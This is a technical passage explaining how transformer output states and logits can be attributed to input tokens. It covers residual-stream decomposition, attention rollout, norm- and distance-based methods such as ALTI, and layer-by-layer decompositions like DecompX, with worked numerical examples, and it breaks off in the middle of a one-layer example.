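# Attributing a transformer's output states to its input tokens by decomposing the residual stream

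## What does it mean to attribute an output state to input tokens?

Token attribution means working out how much each piece of an input text contributed to what a language model computed from it. This report covers transformers, the neural network design behind GPT, Llama and most other language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives debugging wrong outputs and finding biases as common uses of token attribution. Some of the many attribution methods rely on the fact that the vector a transformer holds at each position is a running sum, to which every layer adds something. With some care, one can regroup that sum into one vector for each input token.

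### The steps of a transformer layer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the text is "The keys to the cabinet" and each word is one token. A good model should rate "are" above "is" as the next word, because the subject is "keys", not "cabinet".

The model first looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each token, called the token's embedding $x_i^0$, where $i$ is the position in the text. The dimension $d$ ranges from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Some models add a second vector that encodes the position. A stack of $L$ layers then updates the vectors. The hidden state $x_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and the output state $x_i^L$ is the vector after the last layer.

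Each layer has two parts. An attention sublayer moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-layer network) works on each position by itself. Most current models normalize the vector before each part, an arrangement that goes by the name of pre-normalization. Layer normalization is the operation

$$\mathrm{LN}(y)=\gamma\odot\frac{y-\mu(y)}{\sigma(y)}+\beta,$$

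where $\mu(y)$ and $\sigma(y)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $y$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Below, $\hat{x}_i^{l-1}$ stands for $\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{l-1})$, the normalized input to layer $l$.

The attention sublayer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head $h$ computes a query vector $W_Q\hat{x}_i$ for the current position and a key vector $W_K\hat{x}_j$ for every position up to and including it. The dot products of the query with the keys give the attention weights:

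$$a_{ij}^{l,h}=\operatorname{softmax}_{j\le i}\left(\frac{(W_Q^{l,h}\hat{x}_i^{l-1})\cdot(W_K^{l,h}\hat{x}_j^{l-1})}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. The head also computes a value vector $W_V\hat{x}_j$ for each source position, averages the values with the attention weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$ that brings it back to length $d$. Both matrices act on each source state separately, so one can multiply them together in advance. Their product $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ is the value-output map, and the output of the head is

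$$o_i^{l,h}=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}\,\hat{x}_j^{l-1}.$$

Queries and keys therefore settle how much comes from each position, and the value-output map settles what comes from it. The layer adds all the head outputs to the hidden state, then computes the MLP from the result and adds that too:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+\sum_h o_i^{l,h},$$

$$m_i^l=W_{\text{out}}^l\,g\big(W_{\text{in}}^l\,\mathrm{LN}(\tilde{x}_i^l)\big),\qquad x_i^l=\tilde{x}_i^l+m_i^l.$$

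Here $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $g(\cdot)$ are the MLP's neurons. These equations leave out the bias vectors that some models add inside the attention and MLP sublayers.

After the last layer the model normalizes the output state once more and takes its dot product with one vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is the logit of that word,

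$$z_i[w]=u_w\cdot\mathrm{LN}_f(x_i^L),$$

and $u_w$ is the word's unembedding direction. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Real models differ from this template in small ways. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, a simpler normalization that does not subtract the mean. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the Pythia models compute attention and MLP in parallel from the same state. Neither change affects the additions, which the rest of the argument depends on. Early transformers fit the template less well because they normalize after each addition, so every layer rescales the whole running sum.

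### The output state as a sum of component outputs

Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives

$$x_i^L=x_i^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_h o_i^{l,h}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}m_i^l.$$

This decomposition is exact and requires no frozen quantities, because the model computes its output state by adding these vectors. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the sum has 157 terms: 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and one embedding.

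The running sum's standard name, "residual stream", and much of how people now reason about it trace back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). They described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer gets its input from the stream through one linear map and puts its result back through another. The original transformer paper had stacked the attention heads' results and multiplied the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, which shows that the heads are independent and that their outputs add. They credited earlier work with deriving the same mathematical structure, and they worked it out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

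Since the output state is a sum and a dot product distributes over sums, each component has its own share of every logit. The only obstacle is the final normalization, which divides by $\sigma(x_i^L)$, a number that depends on all the components together. If one holds that number at the value it took on the input in question, the remaining steps are linear, and one can move them onto the unembedding direction:

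$$d_w=\frac{1}{\sigma(x_i^L)}\Big(I-\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big)(\gamma\odot u_w),\qquad z_i[w]=x_i^L\cdot d_w+\beta\cdot u_w.$$

The matrix in the middle subtracts the mean, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are now those of the final normalization. The direct logit attribution of any component output $c$ in the sum is $c\cdot d_w$. The technique grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the hidden state of a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a paper on how language models recall facts, describes direct logit attribution as the same idea applied to individual components.

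One of these numbers means little by itself, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits. A head that contributes 2.0 to both "are" and "is" doesn't favor either word over the other. The two usual remedies are to project onto the difference $d_{\text{are}}-d_{\text{is}}$, which measures how far a component favors "are" over "is", or to subtract the average unembedding vector of the whole vocabulary from $u_w$ before projecting. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses the second.

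A more serious weakness of direct logit attribution is that it counts only what a component adds to the final sum and ignores everything that later layers compute from that addition. Suppose a head in layer 2 adds a vector $v$ with $v\cdot d_w=3$, and a head in layer 7 adds $-v$. The attributions are $+3$ and $-3$, which look like one head promoting the word and another suppressing it, but the two additions cancel and nothing of $v$ remains in the output state. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do remove what earlier components added. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a case in a four-layer model where this makes the method's results misleading.

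### Why components are not tokens

The decomposition does not yet show what "keys" contributed to the prediction after "cabinet", because the only input embedding among the example's 157 terms is that of "cabinet", the token at the position being explained. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*: an embedding makes no direct contribution to the logits at any later position and can influence them only through the layers in between. Taken literally, direct logit attribution would therefore give four of the five tokens a score of zero.

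An obvious next step is to open up the heads. A head's output is already a sum over source positions, so its attribution splits as

$$o_i^{l,h}\cdot d_w=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{l,h}\,\big(W_{OV}^{l,h}\hat{x}_j^{l-1}\big)\cdot d_w .$$

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits a layer's update to a logit in this way, with one term for each position $j$. In the first layer, each term is the contribution of one input token, because $\hat{x}_j^0$ is just the normalized embedding of token $j$. By layer 10, nine layers of attention have added information from other positions to the state at position $j$, so the term for $j$ can't be attributed to token $j$ alone.

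Consider two attention heads in the example, with MLPs and normalization left aside. In layer 1, a head at "to" gives a weight of 0.9 to "keys". In layer 2, a head at "cabinet" gives a weight of 0.8 to "to". Splitting the second head by source position assigns $0.8\,W_{OV}^{2}x_3^1$ to "to". But the state $x_3^1$ contains $0.9\,W_{OV}^{1}x_2^0$, which came from "keys", so the credit given to "to" includes

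$$0.8\times 0.9\; W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}\,x_2^0=0.72\;W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}\,x_2^0 .$$

The preposition gets credit for information it carries from the noun. We can't detect this from the second head's attention weights, because they apply to positions, and the state at a position no longer represents only the token there.

Elhage and colleagues dealt with this in their two-layer models by multiplying everything out, so that every term became a complete path from an input token to the logits. The pair of heads above forms one such path, which they call a virtual attention head. Larger models have too many paths for this to be practical. In a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, a path can pass through any one of the heads in each layer or skip the layer, which makes $13^{12}$ combinations, or about 23 trillion, before counting the different positions each could pass through. For token attribution,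 we only need the total for all paths that start at the same token, not the contribution of each path.

Another idea from the same paper makes such totals well defined. The model is run once to record its attention weights, then run again using those weights instead of computing new ones. In an attention-only model without normalization, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so they split unambiguously into one part per token. Elhage and colleagues could not extend this to MLPs, because the function $g$ is not linear. Later methods also fix the normalization scales and the slopes of $g$ at their values on the given input. This gives a frozen forward pass, in which each token's share can be tracked separately from layer to layer.

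### The problem stated exactly

Choose a position $i$ whose output state needs explaining. The task is to find vectors $x_{i\leftarrow 1}^L,\dots,x_{i\leftarrow i}^L$, one for each input token that position $i$ can attend to, such that

$$x_i^L=\sum_{k=1}^{i}x_{i\leftarrow k}^L+b_i^L .$$

The vector $x_{i\leftarrow k}^L$ is the contribution vector of token $k$. Oh and Schuler (2023) set up the problem this way in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*. The extra term $b_i^L$ collects the contributions of the model's bias vectors, which belong to no particular token. In bidirectional models such as BERT, the sum runs over every position in the text.

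A decomposition is complete if its contributions add up exactly to the quantity it is meant to explain. The equation above is complete only if $b_i^L$ is included. Some methods spread that term over the tokens so that the token vectors alone add up to the total.

Completeness is easy to check and catches many accounting errors, but it is a weak requirement. A decomposition is complete if it gives every token the same vector, $x_i^L$ divided by the number of tokens, or if it gives the entire output state to the first token and zero to the others. We learn nothing about the model from either. A useful decomposition has to derive each token's vector from that token's own embedding by following the model's computation. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman et al., 2026) writes each contribution, biases aside, as a matrix applied to the token's embedding, with a different matrix for every pair of input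 and output positions. The matrices depend on the input text because they contain the attention weights and the other frozen quantities. The resulting vectors describe the computation that took place, so a token can have a large contribution even if removing it would not change the output much.

There is also a choice about what to explain. Atad and colleagues distinguish class-agnostic attribution, which explains the model's processing without reference to any particular output, from class-specific attribution, which explains one output, such as why an image model answered "cat" and not "dog". The equation for $x_i^L$ is class-agnostic. Taking the dot product of both sides with $d_w$ makes it class-specific:

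$$x_i^L\cdot d_w=\sum_{k=1}^{i}x_{i\leftarrow k}^L\cdot d_w+b_i^L\cdot d_w .$$

The token terms now add up to the logit of $w$, apart from constants, so completeness holds for the logit as well as for the output state. One can compute scores for any word in the vocabulary from the vectors, but cannot recover the vectors from the scores for a single word such as "are". The two kinds of attribution can also rank tokens very differently. If "cabinet" contributes a long vector at right angles to $d_{\text{are}}$, it accounts for much of the output state but none of the logit of "are".

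Most existing methods belong to one of three families. Decomposition-based methods use a linearized version of the model to compute each token's contribution vector, or the equivalent share of a logit. Gradient-based methods differentiate a logit or probability with respect to each token's embedding and score the token by the size of the gradient or its dot product with the embedding. Attention-based methods, the oldest of the three for transformers, use the attention weights directly or combine them across heads and layers.

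## Why are attention weights not enough?

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution. They are positive, they sum to one for each position, and the model already computes them. To explain a sentence classifier, for example, one can average the last layer's attention weights across heads and read off the weight that the position feeding the classifier gives to every other position. These averages are called raw attention.

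Attention weights apply to positions, not input tokens, and the difference grows with depth. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model was right 96% of the time, but in the examples they plotted, its raw attention above layer three was almost uniform. In those layers, every state probably held a similar mixture of the whole sentence, so it mattered little which states a head attended to.

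### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of one state that comes from another. For each layer $l$, one averages the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $\bar{A}^l$, whose row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. The residual connection also carries each state forward unchanged, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix in equal parts and then multiplies the layers together:

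$$\hat{A}^l=\tfrac12\bar{A}^l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat{A}^L\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^1.$$

The entry $R_{ik}$ is the estimated share of input token $k$ in the output state at position $i$. Matrix multiplication multiplies the matrix entries along each path from $k$ to $i$, then adds the products from all the paths.

Take a text of two tokens and a model with two identical layers. Token 1 can attend only to itself. Token 2 gives a weight of 0.75 to token 1 and 0.25 to itself. Then

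$$\bar{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.75&0.25\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.375&0.625\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\hat{A}^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.609&0.391\end{pmatrix}.$$

Information from token 1 can reach position 2 in either layer. The path that crosses in layer 2 contributes 0.375, and the path that crosses in layer 1 and then stays at position 2 contributes $0.625\times0.375=0.234$. Token 1's total share is therefore 0.609, and token 2's share is the remaining 0.391.

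Attention flow uses the same graph but treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, and computes the largest flow that could run between an output position and an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the flow between position 2 and token 1 is $0.375+0.375=0.75$, and the flow to token 2 is 0.625. These add up to more than one because each flow is computed separately. The computing time for flow grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout, so doubling the text makes flow take 16 times as long. The later methods in this section build on rollout.

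Rollout is biased toward early tokens in left-to-right models. If the example had twelve identical layers instead of two, token 2's share in its own output state would be $0.625^{12}$, or 0.4%, and token 1 would get the rest, whatever the two words were. Abnar and Zuidema worked with models whose tokens can attend in both directions. They warned that both of their methods would favor the first tokens in left-to-right models, and advised normalizing for the number of positions each token can attend to.

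The more basic problem is that the derivation of rollout writes a layer as $V_{l+1}=(A+I)V_l$, which leaves out the value-output map and the MLP. Rollout would give the right proportions, apart from the choice of one half as the weight for each term, if heads copied states between positions without changing them and the model had no MLPs. Real models transform what they move, and current users of the method tend to say so. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the rollout matrix as a description of propagation through attention, not as the exact evolution of the hidden states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to image models and notes that another limit is that the scores are the same whichever class one wants to explain.

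### Large weights on short vectors

In the sum that forms a head's output, the attention weight is only one of the two factors that determine how long each term $a_{ij}W_{OV}\hat{x}_j$ is. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed to score a source position by the norm of the whole term,

$$\big\lVert a_{ij}W_{OV}\hat{x}_j\big\rVert=a_{ij}\,\big\lVert W_{OV}\hat{x}_j\big\rVert .$$

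Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose transformed vector has length 2. The weighted vectors have lengths 0.09 and 0.2, so the second token adds more than twice as much to the output as the first, even though it gets less attention.

Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that many BERT heads give very large weights to the separator, a special token that only marks where a passage ends, and that changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and compared the attention weights with the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for separators, so the vector tends to be short where the weight is large, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the guess of Clark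 and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Softmax forces the weights to add up to one, but a head can put weight on a token with a very short transformed vector without adding much to its output.

The same method scores a whole layer by summing the vectors from all heads for the same source position, then taking the norm of the total. Summing first matters because two heads can write opposite vectors from the same token, which cancel at least partly in the sum but would both count if their norms were taken separately.

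### Adding the residual connection and normalization

The attention heads produce only part of what leaves the attention sublayer. In BERT, which normalizes after each addition, the output at position $i$ is $\mathrm{LN}(x_i+\sum_h o_i^h)$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split this into one vector for each source position as well. Let $v_{ij}$ be the sum of what all heads bring from position $j$ to position $i$, and add the residual $x_i$ to $v_{ii}$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and every part gets divided by the same standard deviation, so

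$$\mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j v_{ij}\Big)=\sum_j t_{ij}+\beta,\qquad t_{ij}=\gamma\odot\frac{v_{ij}-\mu(v_{ij})}{\sigma\big(\sum_k v_{ik}\big)} .$$

The split is exact, with $\sigma$ and the attention weights taken from the actual run. It lets one check rollout's assumption that attention and the residual connection contribute equally. Kobayashi and colleagues defined the context-mixing ratio as

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert\sum_{j\ne i}t_{ij}\rVert}{\lVert\sum_{j\ne i}t_{ij}\rVert+\lVert t_{ii}\rVert},$$

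which compares what a position receives from elsewhere with what it keeps of its own state. The ratio depends heavily on how much of the sublayer one includes:

| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the weighted value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights averaged with the identity, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
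| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual connection and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judged by the attention weights alone, almost all of a new state comes from other positions. When the whole sublayer is included, less than a fifth does, mainly because the heads' output vectors are much shorter than the vector the residual connection carries. The error compounds over layers. Along the path that stays at one position, a token that keeps half of its state in each of twelve layers ends up with 0.02% of it, while a token that keeps 81% ends up with about 8%. Replacing one half with a better constant wouldn't solve the problem, because the share from other positions varies within and between models. In BERT-base it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%, and the average was 37% in the smallest BERT model and 15% in the largest.

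This analysis ends at the attention sublayer. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) extended it to the end of the layer by including the residual connection around the MLP and the second normalization. They then took norms and multiplied the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout. They had to leave out the MLP's output because the activation function is nonlinear, so the MLP affects their scores only through the standard deviation in the second normalization.

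To find out which components mattered, Modarressi and colleagues added them one at a time and compared the token rankings with those of a gradient-based method. On a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, rollout of the attention weights had an average rank correlation of −0.24 with the gradient scores. Using measured residual shares instead of one half raised this to 0.19. Norms of the value vectors without any residual gave 0.44, and adding the residual connection gave 0.73. Adding the first normalization lowered the correlation to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. Accounting for more of the layer can apparently give worse scores if the account is still incomplete. However, these correlations measure agreement with another attribution method, so they would not convince someone who doubts gradient-based attribution that the scores are right.

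### ALTI: distance instead of length

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. Suppose the position of "cabinet" receives the vectors $(3,0)$ from "keys", $(-3,0)$ from "to" and $(0,4)$ from itself. The first two cancel, so the sum is $(0,4)$. The norms are 3, 3 and 4, so a norm-based score assigns 30% of the result to "keys" and 30% to "to", although together they add nothing to it.

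Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed to measure how close each vector lies to the sum instead. Their method is ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. It starts from the same vectors $t_{ij}$ and the sublayer's output $y_i$, and computes

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-t_{ik}\rVert_1\big)} .$$

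The L1 norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. A vector equal to the output gets the largest possible numerator, and a vector further from the output than the origin is gets zero. In the example, $\lVert y\rVert_1=4$ and the distances are 7, 7 and 0, so ALTI assigns everything to "cabinet". ALTI then applies rollout to the matrices $C^l$ of these shares instead of the attention matrices, which gives $R=C^L\cdots C^1$.

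Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for distrusting the L2 norm that Kobayashi's group had used. First, it ignores direction. In models like BERT, the states of randomly chosen tokens point in roughly the same direction, but the transformed vectors spread out much more, especially in the early layers, so a vector's direction relative to the output carries information that its length does not. Second, a few coordinates in these models take on enormous values, and the L2 norm gives them extra weight by squaring every coordinate. In a vector with one entry of 10 and nine entries of 1, the large entry makes up 53% of the L1 norm but 92% of the squared L2 norm. In Ferrando and colleagues' token-deletion tests, replacing norms with distances brought most of the improvement, and switching from L2 to L1 distances usually added a little more.

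ALTI stops at the attention sublayer. Including the second normalization made almost no difference when tested, although it had made a large difference to GlobEnc. This contrast may arise because a normalization's learned scales can enlarge a few coordinates, which an L2 norm then exaggerates.

ALTI is class-agnostic. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* extends it to the logits of language models, under the name ALTI-Logit. Let $\delta_j^l$ be the part of layer $l$'s update to a word's logit that comes from source position $j$, summed over heads. ALTI-Logit divides each $\delta_j^l$ among the input tokens in the proportions that ALTI estimates for the state at $j$, and sums over positions and layers:

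$$s_k=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j\le i}\delta_j^l\,M_{jk}^{l-1},\qquad M^{l-1}=C^{l-1}\cdots C^1,\quad M^0=I .$$

In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the state at the first position and a quarter of the state at the second, so its score from that layer is $10\cdot\tfrac12+4\cdot\tfrac14=6$. Unlike rollout scores, these scores can be negative, because a head can lower a logit. They don't add up to the whole logit, because the method doesn't divide the MLPs' contributions among tokens. The paper studies those contributions separately, neuron by neuron. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) later adapted ALTI-Logit to the Llama family, which meant handling RMSNorm and an attention variant in which several query heads share keys and values.

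### Value zeroing and information flow routes

Every method so far either leaves out the MLP or treats it as secondary. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) includes it because its method, value zeroing, recomputes the layer instead of decomposing it. To measure how much position $i$ depends on position $j$, the method sets the value vector of $j$ to zero in all heads, runs the layer again, and takes the cosine distance between the new state at $i$ and the original one. The queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights, stay the same, whereas deleting the token would change them. The layer has to be rerun for each token, and completeness doesn't apply to the resulting distances because they aren't shares of a total. Mohebbi and colleagues also objected to the low mixing ratios of Kobayashi's group. They argued that a state arriving through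 the residual connection already contains context from earlier layers, so it shouldn't all count as the token's own information. For scores that cover the whole model, they too combined their layer matrices by rollout.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, reused ALTI's layer scores to find a small graph of the heads and positions that led to a prediction. They start from the output state and keep each incoming connection whose vector accounts for more than a threshold share of the sum, such as 4%. They then move down to the states those connections come from and repeat. The MLP counts as one connection from a position to itself. Earlier methods found such graphs by activation patching, which reruns the model many times with internal values swapped in from a carefully matched second text. Ferrando and Voita's method needs one forward pass and no second text. For a batch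 of 50 examples they report 5 seconds, against 8 minutes for an automated patching algorithm. Their method is less specific, however, because heads that are active on nearly any text also pass the threshold. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both techniques on multilingual models, likewise found that information flow routes tend to include more generic components and give larger graphs. The threshold also applies one step at a time, so a connection is kept if it matters to the state directly above it, even if later layers discard the part it carried.

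### What gets lost between layers

GlobEnc, ALTI and the whole-model version of value zeroing all follow rollout in turning vectors into single numbers within each layer before combining the layers. Better layer scores cannot fix this weakness. In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) called it the most important weakness of such methods, including their own earlier GlobEnc.

Shares don't record the direction of each token's contribution, which can determine what later heads pass on. Suppose the state at "to" after layer 1 is $(1,1)$, where $(1,0)$ came from "keys" and $(0,1)$ from "to" itself. Norms and ALTI both reasonably give each token a share of one half. In layer 2, a head at "cabinet" attends to "to", and its value-output map keeps the first coordinate and erases the second. Everything "cabinet" receives from "to" through this head therefore originated with "keys", but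 rollout still splits it evenly between the two tokens. If the head kept the second coordinate instead, everything would come from "to". No single pair of shares for the state at "to" is right for both heads, and a model with twelve heads per layer may contain both.

Cancellation across layers goes missing in the same way, and here ALTI's distances don't help. Leave MLPs and normalization aside, and suppose the state at "to" is now $(-2,6)$, with $(-2,0)$ from "keys" and $(0,6)$ from "to". In layer 2, the position of "cabinet" collects $(2,0)$ directly from "keys", $(-2,6)$ from "to" and $(3,0)$ from itself, which makes $(3,6)$. The two vectors that trace back to "keys" cancel, so its true contribution is zero. ALTI assigns $\tfrac29$ of the result to the state at "keys", $\tfrac49$ to the state at "to" and $\tfrac39$ to "cabinet". It also finds that a quarter of the state at "to" came from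 "keys". Multiplying through, "keys" gets

$$\tfrac29+\tfrac49\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac13,$$

and so do "to" and "cabinet". The method gives three equal scores, one of them to a token that contributed nothing. ALTI-Logit has the same problem, since only its last step uses signed numbers and the proportions below that step come from ALTI.

The general reason, according to Atad and colleagues, is that attention mixes information between positions while MLPs mix it between the coordinates of a vector, and a matrix with one entry for each pair of tokens cannot represent both. In a model with 768 dimensions, the frozen forward pass connects each input token to each output state through a 768 × 768 matrix, and rollout replaces those 589,824 numbers with one. DecompX avoids this loss by passing vectors from layer to layer and converting them to scores only at the end.

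## How can an output state be written as a sum over input tokens?

Splitting an output state among the input tokens requires every layer to process the parts of a state separately and return parts that add up to the correct new state. Matrix multiplications and additions do this, but softmax, the division by $\sigma$ in normalization and the activation function $g$ do not, because their effect on one part depends on all the others. The frozen forward pass avoids this dependence by holding the attention weights, normalization scales and slopes of $g$ constant.

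Two papers from 2023 describe layer-by-layer procedures for this. Oh and Schuler's procedure is for left-to-right language models that normalize before each sublayer, and DecompX, by Modarressi and colleagues, is for BERT-style encoders that normalize after each addition. The order of the steps differs, but the rules for each step are nearly the same.

### Passing one vector per token through a layer

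Suppose the states entering layer $l$ already split into one part per input token and a bias part:

$$x_j^{l-1}=\sum_k x_{j\leftarrow k}^{l-1}+b_j^{l-1}.$$

We want the same kind of split for the states that leave the layer. At the bottom of the model each position holds only its own token, so the starting vectors are

$$x_{j\leftarrow k}^0=\begin{cases}x_j^0 & \text{if } j=k,\\ 0 & \text{if } j\neq k,\end{cases}\qquad b_j^0=0 .$$

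In models that add a position vector to the token embedding, $x_j^0$ includes that vector, so a token's contribution in Oh and Schuler's decomposition also includes the effect of its position. Llama and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so position affects the decomposition only through the attention weights.

The first operation in a layer is normalization. Each part gets centered by its own mean but divided by the standard deviation of the full state:

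$$\hat{x}_{j\leftarrow k}^{l-1}=\gamma\odot\frac{x_{j\leftarrow k}^{l-1}-\mu(x_{j\leftarrow k}^{l-1})}{\sigma(x_j^{l-1})},\qquad \hat{b}_j^{l-1}=\gamma\odot\frac{b_j^{l-1}-\mu(b_j^{l-1})}{\sigma(x_j^{l-1})}+\beta .$$

With this split, which Kobayashi's group had used for a single layer, the parts add up to $\hat{x}_j^{l-1}$. Dividing each part by its own standard deviation would break this sum and rescale parts of length 0.01 and 10 to about the same length.

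Attention comes next. The weights stay at their recorded values, and the value-output map acts on each part:

$$\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow k}^{l}=x_{i\leftarrow k}^{l-1}+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}\,\hat{x}_{j\leftarrow k}^{l-1}.$$

The first term is the residual connection. In the second term, $j$ is the position the head reads from, and $k$ is the token through which the information entered the model. The bias part follows the same rule and also picks up a constant $c_{\text{attn}}^l$, which collects the sublayer's own bias vectors:

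$$\tilde{b}_i^{l}=b_i^{l-1}+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}\,\hat{b}_j^{l-1}+c_{\text{attn}}^l .$$

The constant is the same at every position because the attention weights add up to one, so a weighted average of identical bias vectors is that same vector. The sum of $\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow k}^l$ over $k$, plus $\tilde{b}_i^l$, equals the state $\tilde{x}_i^l$ that the model computed, because when we sum over $k$ before $j$, the parts $\hat{x}_{j\leftarrow k}$ and $\hat{b}_j$ add up to the full vector $\hat{x}_j$.

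Keeping $j$ and $k$ separate solves the problem with "The keys to the cabinet". When a head at "cabinet" reads the state at "to", the portion that came from "keys" is attributed to "keys", so the term $0.72\,W_{OV}^2W_{OV}^1x_2^0$ is included in $x_{5\leftarrow 2}$. The decomposition also handles cancellation across layers correctly. When "keys" contributes $(2,0)$ to "cabinet" directly and $(-2,0)$ through "to", the two sum to the zero vector, whereas ALTI gave "keys" a third of the total.

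The last step is the MLP. Let $p_i^l$ be its normalized input, with parts $p_{i\leftarrow k}^l$ and $p_{i,b}^l$ that follow the normalization rule above. The numbers that enter the activation function are $\zeta_i^l=W_{\text{in}}^l\,p_i^l+c_{\text{in}}^l$. For each neuron one picks a straight line that passes through the point where the neuron actually operated on this input, with slope $\theta$ and intercept $\eta$:

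$$g(\zeta_i^l)=\theta_i^l\odot\zeta_i^l+\eta_i^l .$$

Oh and Schuler use the tangent to $g$ at that point, and Modarressi and colleagues use the line from the origin, for which $\eta$ is zero. The same slope then applies to every token's part:

$$m_{i\leftarrow k}^l=W_{\text{out}}^l\big(\theta_i^l\odot W_{\text{in}}^l\,p_{i\leftarrow k}^l\big),\qquad x_{i\leftarrow k}^l=\tilde{x}_{i\leftarrow k}^l+m_{i\leftarrow k}^l .$$

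Everything that belongs to no token goes into the bias part:

$$b_i^l=\tilde{b}_i^l+W_{\text{out}}^l\Big(\theta_i^l\odot\big(W_{\text{in}}^l\,p_{i,b}^l+c_{\text{in}}^l\big)+\eta_i^l\Big)+c_{\text{out}}^l .$$

If we add up the MLP terms for all tokens and the bias, the bracket becomes $\theta_i^l\odot\zeta_i^l+\eta_i^l$, which equals $g(\zeta_i^l)$. The total is the MLP's true output plus the state it started from, which is $x_i^l$. Each layer keeps the sum intact, so after $L$ layers

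$$x_i^L=\sum_{k}x_{i\leftarrow k}^L+b_i^L .$$

The final normalization and the unembedding follow the same rules, so a logit can also be written as a sum of parts. For BERT classifiers, DecompX continues the decomposition through the classification head, which has its own activation function. Modarressi and colleagues also divide the bias part among the tokens at every step, so the token scores alone add up to the class logit.

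Oh and Schuler call the decomposition exact for any activation function that is differentiable almost everywhere. It is exact in the sense that the parts add up to what the model computed. The individual parts aren't unique, because any line through the neuron's operating point would preserve the total, and different lines assign different amounts to the tokens.

### One layer with numbers

In a small example, a text of two tokens with embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ passes through one layer with a single attention head. Token 2 attends to token 1 with weight 0.75 and to itself with weight 0.25. The value-output map doubles every vector. The MLP has one ReLU neuron, which takes the dot product of the state with $(1,-0.5)$ and writes its output along $(0,1)$. The example omits normalization and biases.

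At position 2 the head collects

$$0.75\cdot2\cdot(1,0)+0.25\cdot2\cdot(0,1)=(1.5,\,0.5).$$

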